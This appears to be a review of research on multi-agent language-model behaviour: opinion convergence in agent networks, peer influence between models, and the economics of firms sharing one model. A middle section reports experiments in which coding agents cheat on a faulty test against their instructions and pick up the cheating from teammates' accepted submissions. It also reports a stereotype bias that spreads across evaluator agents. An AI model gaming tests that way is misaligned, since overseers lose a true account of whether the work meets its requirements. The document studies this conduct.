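A more direct method is to run the same agents with and without interaction. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration or left-right politics for ten rounds. Each agent had a role, such as nurse or accountant, and a starting stance between −1 (strongly against) and +1 (strongly for). Twelve agents started on each side and one started neutral. Thirteen agents were also instructed to favour information that supported their beliefs.

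In every round of the group runs after the first, each agent read its own last reply and those of its neighbours, and all 25 then answered at once. In the solo runs, the same agents read only their own last reply. Group and solo runs shared a first round, so any later difference between them came from reading neighbours' replies or from chance. A separate model scored each agent's stance from its text.

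The researchers used three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) and three random seeds. They did 36 solo runs and 108 group runs, 36 on each of three networks. Diversity, measured as the variance of the stances, averaged 0.573 after the first round.

| Network | Neighbours per agent | Final variance | Loss beyond the solo runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (solo) | 0 | 0.324 | |
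| Small world (a ring with a few long-distance links) | 6 | 0.165 | 0.159 |
| Two blocks with few links between them | 6.4 to 7.1 | 0.097 | 0.227 |
| Fully linked | 24 | 0.075 | 0.249 |

Variance fell by an average of 0.460 in the groups and 0.249 when the same agents ran alone, so a little over half of the apparent convergence would have happened without any interaction. Subtracting the solo loss leaves an average loss of 0.212, and the group ended less diverse than its solo run in 98 of 108 cases.

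Training may not explain all of the solo loss. Nearly all of the loss happened between the first and second rounds, and only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their stance. Removing that instruction may have caused some of the drop.

Agents became more moderate alone but more extreme in groups, so interaction did more than speed up the solo drift. Their average distance from neutral fell from 0.70 to 0.60 alone and rose to 0.78 in groups. In 53 of the group runs, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side, and in 21 of those all 25 agents reached the same extreme. If agents had averaged their neighbours' opinions, a population that started evenly balanced would have ended near neutral. The result looks more like a coordination game with two consensus states, though again nothing rewarded agreement.

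The networks made less difference than Morris's condition might suggest. In the two-block network, the agents' starting stances were unrelated to their blocks, so there was no split between blocks to sustain. About four in five links ran inside a block, which would be enough to sustain such a split at r = 1/2 if the links were spread evenly. Final variance differed clearly only between the fully linked network and the small world, and that difference was no longer clear when the researchers used the agents' self-declared stances. Those two networks also have different numbers of links, so the shape of the network may not be the cause.

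Fadel and colleagues also checked whether neighbours ended up more alike than other pairs. In the 40 runs on the two sparser networks that still had agents on both sides, they compared the share of links joining agents on the same side with the share after shuffling the sides randomly among the agents. Neighbours were clearly more alike in only five runs. They may still have influenced each other, because influence that reaches everyone leaves neighbours no more alike than other pairs. Shuffling the neighbours while the agents are still interacting is a better test, and when Passaro and colleagues did that, populations that had always settled no longer did.

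### Three attempts to keep opinions apart

Fadel and colleagues tested three ways to preserve diversity:

- With Private Anchor, each agent writes a private reply as well as a public one. Its prompt tells it to lean on its own view, most strongly when several neighbours have just followed the group in the same direction.
- Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate (OBMRD) removes names and near-duplicates from the neighbours' arguments and brings back arguments from a side that has nearly vanished. The agent answers twice, with the two sides in opposite orders, and its stance changes only if both answers move it the same way. An agent that hasn't changed for two rounds also has to answer a devil's advocate.
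- With Role-Grounding Reasoning, each agent first writes a sentence about the everyday concerns of its own role and must then reason from it.

| Method | Final variance | Share of the loss beyond solo that it prevented | Runs that kept more variance than without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | | |
| Private Anchor (public replies) | 0.179 | 31% | 65 of 108 |
| OBMRD | 0.226 | 53% | 84 of 108 |
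| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 0.187 | 35% | 74 of 108 |

The researchers conclude that these methods mostly delay the collapse, by about one round, since variance still halved by the tenth round in most runs. Halving is a harsh standard, because the agents lost 44% of their variance even when alone, which no change to how they read each other could prevent. Compared with the solo runs, OBMRD prevented about half of the additional loss caused by interaction. Its real effect may be smaller, because the model that scored the stances also helped to run the method. The agents may also have become less responsive to good arguments.

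A simpler remedy is to collect every agent's judgment before any of them reads the others' judgments. By the second round, 62% to 69% of the groups' total loss had already occurred.

### Panels of reviewers and mixed models

Ganesh and colleagues studied agents with practical jobs. Four reviewers scored code while another agent rewrote it, four evaluators scored job applicants, and three reviewers scored papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each panel worked for five rounds, and the researchers compared successive rounds in three ways:

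- Conformity means that the variance of the agents' scores falls.
- Polarisation means that their average score moves closer to either end of the scale. (This is almost the opposite of a polarised equilibrium.)
- Inertia means that the average score changes less than it did in the round before.

All three patterns appeared in all three jobs. In most settings the variance fell to about half its starting value or less. But these measures compare a panel with its own past, not with agents that worked alone, so they can't show how much of the change came from interaction. The code reviewers' scores might have converged because the code had improved. Inertia would also appear in almost any process that is settling down, whatever the cause.

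The hiring experiment gives better evidence of interaction because the researchers controlled the exposure. They instructed one evaluator to favour ethnic or gender stereotypes for two rounds. The bias spread to the other evaluators and remained after the researchers removed the instruction.

Other results suggest that sameness comes from shared training. The panels cut the overall rate of security flaws in code by up to half, but some kinds of flaw became more common in code that the reviewers considered ready to use. Several of these kinds were the same across different models. In peer review, the gap between favoured and disfavoured research areas widened over the rounds, and different models again favoured the same areas. Mixing models from different families didn't solve either problem.

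Mixing model families doesn't reliably reduce influence either. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) paired seven open models on tasks such as detecting sarcasm. They looked at cases where the two models first gave different answers, so a shared tendency to give one answer can't explain their later agreement. Models often switched after reading the other's answer and explanation. Other families had 17% to 79% less influence on GPT-OSS 20B than its own copies did, depending on the task. They had 13% to 27% more influence on Llama 3.3 70B than its own copies did.

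How far a model changed its answers depended more on the model itself than on which model it was reading. Training therefore affects sameness through both the answers models give alone and how readily they abandon them. The answers a model gives alone are a poor guide to how easily it will change them. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave nearly the same answer every time when alone but was the easiest of the large models to sway.

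### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on how agents pick up cheating from each other, with predictions and analyses fixed in advance. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to write code specially to pass a test, and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

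In many of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions. Vaid often planted this record and so decided what each agent saw. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| An empty team record | 6% |
| No teammates' work, but a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
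| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |

The model's weights were the same in every row, so its training alone can't explain the differences between rows. But training did affect how agents responded. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

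Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share in that later round was 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

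That last comparison is weaker evidence than the planted records, because Vaid didn't assign most agents their cheating neighbours. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 2% of its network, so most of the first 11% can't have copied it. Some were probably responding to honest code that failed. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none who saw an empty record. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so combining the two problems in one comparison would overstate the neighbours' influence.

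### Threshold or imitation?

A cheat passes the faulty test however many neighbours also cheat, so this isn't a coordination game. A payoff-maximising agent could still respond to its neighbours by learning from them. Suppose it gains v from an accepted submission, believes that a cheat will be accepted with probability q, and counts breaking the rule as a cost c. It then cheats when

qv > c

An accepted cheat raises q, and so does the sentence about the visible tests. This fits the large increases in the table. A rejected cheat should lower q, but agents that saw one still cheated far more often than agents with an empty record.

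Plain imitation explains why agents copied rejected cheats, but not why they copied the same code much more often when it was labeled as accepted in the record.

Vaid suggests that the record gives agents both permission to cheat and a method. Every correct solution failed, so a teammate's cheat showed them code that passed, and they still know what passes after a rejection. The method alone had a smaller effect, though. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no source, 12 of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 who saw no cheat.

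The effect of further examples also fits learning better than repeated imitation. With GPT-5.6 Terra, 17% of agents cheated when the record held no accepted cheats and 58% when it held one. If each further cheat had swayed the same proportion of the remaining honest agents, three accepted cheats would have raised the share to 89%, but the actual share was 68%. An agent that already knows that a cheat works, and that the system accepts it, learns little from seeing it again.

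In another setting, the share of neighbours needed to sway an agent was smaller for agents with more contacts, but the number needed was larger. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told Mistral 7B agents how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share the post once 28% to 34% of them had, or about six or seven contacts. An agent with 152 contacts needed only 8% to 12%, or 12 to 18 contacts. Best-response theory can allow for this by giving agents with more links a lower percentage threshold, but an operator would have to measure those thresholds, which also depended on the post.

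It is unclear whether agents count neighbours. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) found that reading a feed made agents' wording more alike, but found no reliable difference between posts from many sources and the same amount of exposure from one source. If that holds more generally, one agent that posts often could have as much influence as several neighbours.

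### What can an observer infer from agreement?

Suppose an observer sees 100 deployed agents reach the same conclusion. Whatever the cause, they may provide much less evidence than 100 independent judgments would. If the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, a formula in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) implies that m agents carry as much information as

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. At ρ = 0.25, 100 agents are worth 3.9, and no number of agents is worth more than four.

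An observer can't tell from agreement alone whether the agents influenced each other. Economists call a version of this the reflection problem, after work by Charles Manski in 1993. *Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) explains that when a group's behavior results from its members responding to each other, an observer can't work out their influence without some variation from outside.

The cause of sameness is harder to identify when agents choose their own contacts. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed a year of posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network for language models. Agents tended to follow others that were already similar to them, and linked agents became more similar the longer their link lasted. Influence would produce this increase in similarity, but so would agents unfollowing those that differed from them, or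 a platform change that made all agents more alike.

Two studies of Moltbook, another social network for AI agents, reach quite different conclusions. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that the average content of posts soon stabilised, while individual posts stayed varied and agents barely adapted to those they dealt with. Someone who tracked only the average might have wrongly concluded that the population was settling through interaction. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that agents did converge on the norms of their communities, and posted more after receiving many upvotes. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right.

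Knowing who acted first helps separate influence from shared training, because an agent can't respond to a choice nobody has made. If the earliest agents, who had no one else's choices to read, already agree as much as the later ones, influence isn't needed to explain the agreement. If agreement appears only after agents start reading each other, influence is more likely, though a model update at the same time could have the same effect. *Causal Peer Effect Analysis with Irreversible Decisions* (2025) finds that the order of decisions can separate influence from shared causes in large networks, but less reliably in data from many small ones.

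An operator can distinguish interaction from shared training much better than an outside observer can, by rerunning the agents with each other's messages hidden or replaced with randomly chosen ones. This may show that the agents influenced each other, but it doesn't show that they gain by matching. Before using Morris's condition to predict whether a split will last, an operator would have to check that agents in the minority keep their actions when enough of their neighbours share them.

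## Does competition between deployers lead to one model or several?

How much sameness shared training produces depends on how many firms deploy the same model. Each firm chooses its own model, so model choice is also a game, with firms as the players and models as the actions.

### A payoff with both parts

Some reasons for choosing a model become stronger as more firms use it. Tools and prompts written for a popular model are easier to find, partners' agents are more likely to work well with it, and serving it may cost less per user. Other reasons become weaker, because firms that share a model make the same mistakes, compete for the same job applicants or trades, and have less to offer customers that their rivals don't.

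Higher average quality does not fit either group, because a better model keeps this advantage however many firms use it. It works like the built-in preferences described earlier.

Suppose many firms choose between models M and N, and a share s of them use M. Each firm gains c times the share of firms on its own model through compatibility, and loses k times that share through crowding. M is also better by q. The payoffs are

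M: q + (c − k)s

N: (c − k)(1 − s)

M is therefore ahead by q + (c − k)(2s − 1), which is zero at

s* = 1/2 − q/(2(c − k))

If c is larger than k, the game is a coordination game and s* is the threshold. If k is larger, it is an anti-coordination game and the market settles at share s*.

| Quality lead q | Compatibility c | Crowding k | s* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 30% | All on M if more than 30% start there, all on N if fewer do |
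| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 70% | 70% on M, 30% on N |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Above 100% | All on M |

The last row shows that model monoculture can arise even in an anti-coordination game, if one model's quality lead exceeds k − c. The firms' average payoff is 0.10 when all use M, but would be 0.14 if only 80% did. They all adopt M anyway because each firm ignores the crowding it causes for the others.

The balance can also change as a model spreads. Suppose the gain from using M instead of an in-house system is s − s² − 0.1, where s is the share of firms using M. Each new adopter makes M more attractive until half the firms use it, and less attractive after that. If fewer than about 11% of firms use M, they abandon it. Above that share, it spreads until about 89% of firms use it.

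### When a better algorithm leaves everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan study two firms that hire in random order, each taking one person from the same pool. Each firm uses either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm, and hires the highest-ranked remaining candidate. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

A small example shows how this can hurt them. Suppose only one of three candidates is good. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 65% of the time, second 20% and third 15%. A human evaluator does so 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. The other two candidates appear in random order. Each firm's chance of hiring the good candidate is then:

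| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 42.25% | 44% |

If both firms use the algorithm, the first to hire gets the good candidate 65% of the time and the second 20%, an average of 42.5%. If both use their own evaluators, the first firm gets the good candidate only 60% of the time. But when it fails, the second firm's independent evaluator ranks the good candidate above the remaining weak one 70% of the time. The second firm therefore gets the good candidate 28% of the time overall, and the average is 44%.

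Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both firms adopt it and both do worse than if neither had. The firms do best in total when only one uses the algorithm, but the other would then gain by adopting it too.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen for any level of human accuracy, under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking. The proof sets the algorithm's accuracy so that a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. If both firms use the algorithm, each then does as well as a firm using its own evaluator against a rival using the algorithm. By the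 second condition, this is worse than if both used their own evaluators. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate gives both firms a strict incentive to adopt it, but still leaves them worse off than if both used their own evaluators.

If the algorithm's lead in accuracy is smaller, the two firms may make different choices. Suppose the algorithm in the example ranks the good candidate first 63% of the time, second 20% and third 17%. A firm whose rival uses it then has a 41.5% chance of hiring the good candidate if it adopts the algorithm too and a 43% chance if it keeps its own evaluator, so only one firm adopts. Kleinberg and Raghavan find the same progression in one of their ranking models, from one adopter to two as the algorithm improves.

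The losses in the examples are small. In one, two firms lose about 4% of the value of their hires. In another, three firms each get 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the firms' hires in equilibrium are worth at least half as much as in the best possible arrangement, for any number of firms and sources of advice. In equilibrium, earlier firms may already have taken candidates that later firms would hire in the best arrangement. If those candidates are worth at least half the best total, so are the equilibrium hires. Otherwise, at least half the best total is still available to firms that switch to the source they use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, their hires must already be worth at least that much.

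The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Under these assumptions, the worst-case loss is half, which would be serious but is a poor guide to losses in typical markets. If sources are systematically biased, the loss can be larger, with no fixed limit.

### The cost of reading the same page

A hiring example from Ballestero and colleagues separates the effect of sharing an information source from any difference in accuracy. Half of the applicants are highly productive, and two firms can each hire a quarter of the applicants. Each firm's AI agent reads either the CVs or the cover letters. Both sources give a score of 1 for a highly productive applicant and 0 for any other, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Applicants with two offers are equally likely to prefer either firm.

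If both agents read the same source, the firms make offers to the same people. Together they hire half of all applicants, so the cut-off is the median score, 0.5. A productive applicant passes if the noise is above −0.5, which happens 69% of the time. Because half of all applicants are productive and half are hired, 69% of the people hired are productive.

If the agents read different sources, each applicant has two chances, so the firms must raise the cut-off to about 1.05 to avoid hiring too many people. A productive applicant then passes each screen 48% of the time and at least one 73% of the time. Other applicants pass at least one 27% of the time. The share of productive workers rises to 73%, although neither agent has become more accurate. A single shared source would need about 18% less noise to do as well.

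### Platforms that choose models for users

Firms also compete for customers with different needs. In *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026), each platform chooses a model from a common pool, and each user goes to the platform whose model scores highest for that type of user. If platforms tie, they divide those users equally. A platform's payoff is the number of users it attracts, weighted by how well its model serves them.

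One example has two platforms and two equally common types of user. Model 1 scores 0.90 for type A and 0.35 for type B, while model 2 scores 0.85 and 0.80. The platforms choose different models, even though model 2 is much better on average. The platform with model 1 attracts all the type A users and earns 0.45. If it switched to model 2, it would share both types of user with the other platform and earn 0.41.

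With the same scores, the platforms choose different models only if type A makes up between about 46% and 58% of users. Below that range both choose model 2, and above it both choose model 1. At 60%, for example, if one platform offers model 1, the other earns 0.34 by also offering model 1 and splitting all the users, and 0.32 by offering model 2 and serving only type B. Both therefore offer model 1, which scores 0.35 for type B users, although model 2 would score 0.80 for them.

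Adding a model can reduce the number of models in use. Suppose the two types are equally common again and a third model scores 0.91 for type A and 0.77 for type B. The platform on model 1 switches to model 3, which is slightly better for type A. The other platform now earns 0.40 with model 2 but would earn 0.42 if it also used model 3 and split both types with the first platform, so it switches too. The market goes from two models to one, and the average score users receive falls from 0.85 to 0.84. If the second platform had stayed on model 2, the average would have risen to 0.855.

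Some of these games have no pure equilibrium, so platforms that revise their choices one at a time can cycle. Wei and colleagues saw one such cycle in simulations with image generators. They also report that adding distinct models made the market more diverse, while adding close substitutes for the leader made it less diverse. But their main measure of diversity is how evenly users are spread across platforms. When every platform offers the same model, users are spread perfectly evenly, so this measure can miss a model monoculture.

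Firms that share a model can still use it differently. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024), players use the same language model but choose its temperature. Higher temperatures make its answers more varied, but very high ones make them worse. Stronger competition leads players to choose higher temperatures in equilibrium, so competition can reduce action monoculture even while model monoculture remains.

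### How much does changing supplier help?

Changing supplier may not help a firm avoid many shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Choosing uniformly at random among the wrong answers would have given 13% and 33%.

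Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may arise because accurate models mostly fail on questions where one wrong answer is more tempting than the others.

Firms have less reason to choose different models when errors are correlated across suppliers. Suppose a firm on a different model causes a fraction ρ of the crowding that a firm on the same model does. Changing models then avoids only the remaining 1 − ρ, so k in the formula for s* becomes (1 − ρ)k. In the second row of the first table, ρ = 0.5 reduces k from 0.8 to 0.4, and the whole market moves to M instead of settling at 70%. However, a mixture of models would also have protected firms less when errors are correlated.

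Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 20 language models and real CVs. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If each firm had instead picked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% would have got no interview, though some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

In a version where each firm could hire only one person, firms did worst at hiring the strongest applicants when they all used the same model. They did best with the latest models from different companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random, but their higher accuracy made up for the lost diversity. Applicants who were hired, however, got jobs they liked more when all the firms shared a model, because the offers went to the same people, who could then choose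 among them.

Correlation across suppliers also appears in financial trading. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and true value. The remaining parts were more correlated between more capable models. Sharing a provider had no significant effect, but only about three of the 21 pairs of models can have shared one, so the test could easily have missed an effect. Kim and colleagues had far more pairs and found an effect of sharing a provider on both leaderboards.

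This limits the benefit of adding models, as agents' correlated judgments do. Ross and colleagues estimate that averaging over infinitely many models would still leave a variance of 0.010 in these remaining parts, about half the 0.021 for a single model.

Correlation isn't always harmful. The researchers also simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as the models' share grew. They then gave every agent commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower estimate. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times the error with only random traders. Each simulated market used one model, so the simulations don't test whether a mixture would have done better. A mixture might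 not have helped much, since every agent would still have read the same false commentary.

The seven models answered the scenarios separately, so these correlations can arise without traders copying each other. Language models may herd less than people. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which models followed their own private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for financial professionals. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes another experiment in which models copied analysts' ratings, and notes that nobody has tested which behavior dominates in live markets.

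Even when firms in a market have installed several models, one model can place most of the orders. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets in which five agents on each of three small models could trade or hold. After a factual announcement of layoffs, the Mistral agents placed 17.5% of the orders, and sell orders outnumbered buy orders by 54. When the announcement also included explanations, the Mistral agents placed 57.4%, and buy orders outnumbered sell orders by 55. Counting installed models can therefore overstate how diverse the firms' behavior is.

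### Do firms choose models the way the theory assumes?

Firms often have reason to revise their choice of model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and on Microsoft Azure. The most-used model on OpenRouter usually led for only a few months. The ten most-used models in December 2025 had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that the number of developers offering the best combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years.

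This turnover hasn't produced a single model for everyone. Demirer and colleagues find that different models lead in different uses, such as programming and marketing, as in the market game when users' needs differ. But more than half of firms use only one model in a given month, and most of the others put over 90% of their usage on one. A market with several popular models can therefore consist of firms that are each a monoculture. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, so its data may not reflect how other firms behave, but the figures on how many models a firm uses come from Azure.

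Frequent revision doesn't necessarily bring the market to an equilibrium, because each new model changes the payoffs. If the quality leader changes every few months, firms may still be responding to one release when the next arrives. A release can also lead many firms to switch at about the same time, which can cause overshooting in an anti-coordination game. Contracts and the need to retest prompts delay switching at some firms, much like the skipped turns that help agents settle.

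Firms may not respond to each other's choices at all. A firm can compare models' prices and test scores, but it often can't see which models its rivals use. When many firms use the same model, the only visible effect may be slightly worse hires or trades, and Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that such losses could be hard to notice. In the minority game, a stronger model lost advantage as more agents used it, and a firm would find it just as hard to trace that kind of loss to its rivals' choices.

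If firms ignore crowding, they will converge more than the theory predicts. In the second row of the first table, 70% of firms settle on M when they account for crowding. When they consider only quality and compatibility, all of them move to M once more than 17% use it. Better information would correct that mistake, but it would not resolve the prisoner's dilemma in the hiring example, where both firms know exactly how much they lose by sharing the algorithm and using it is still each firm's best choice. Ross and colleagues suggest that deployers may need to coordinate to keep a mixture of models, since each has a reason to use the most capable one.
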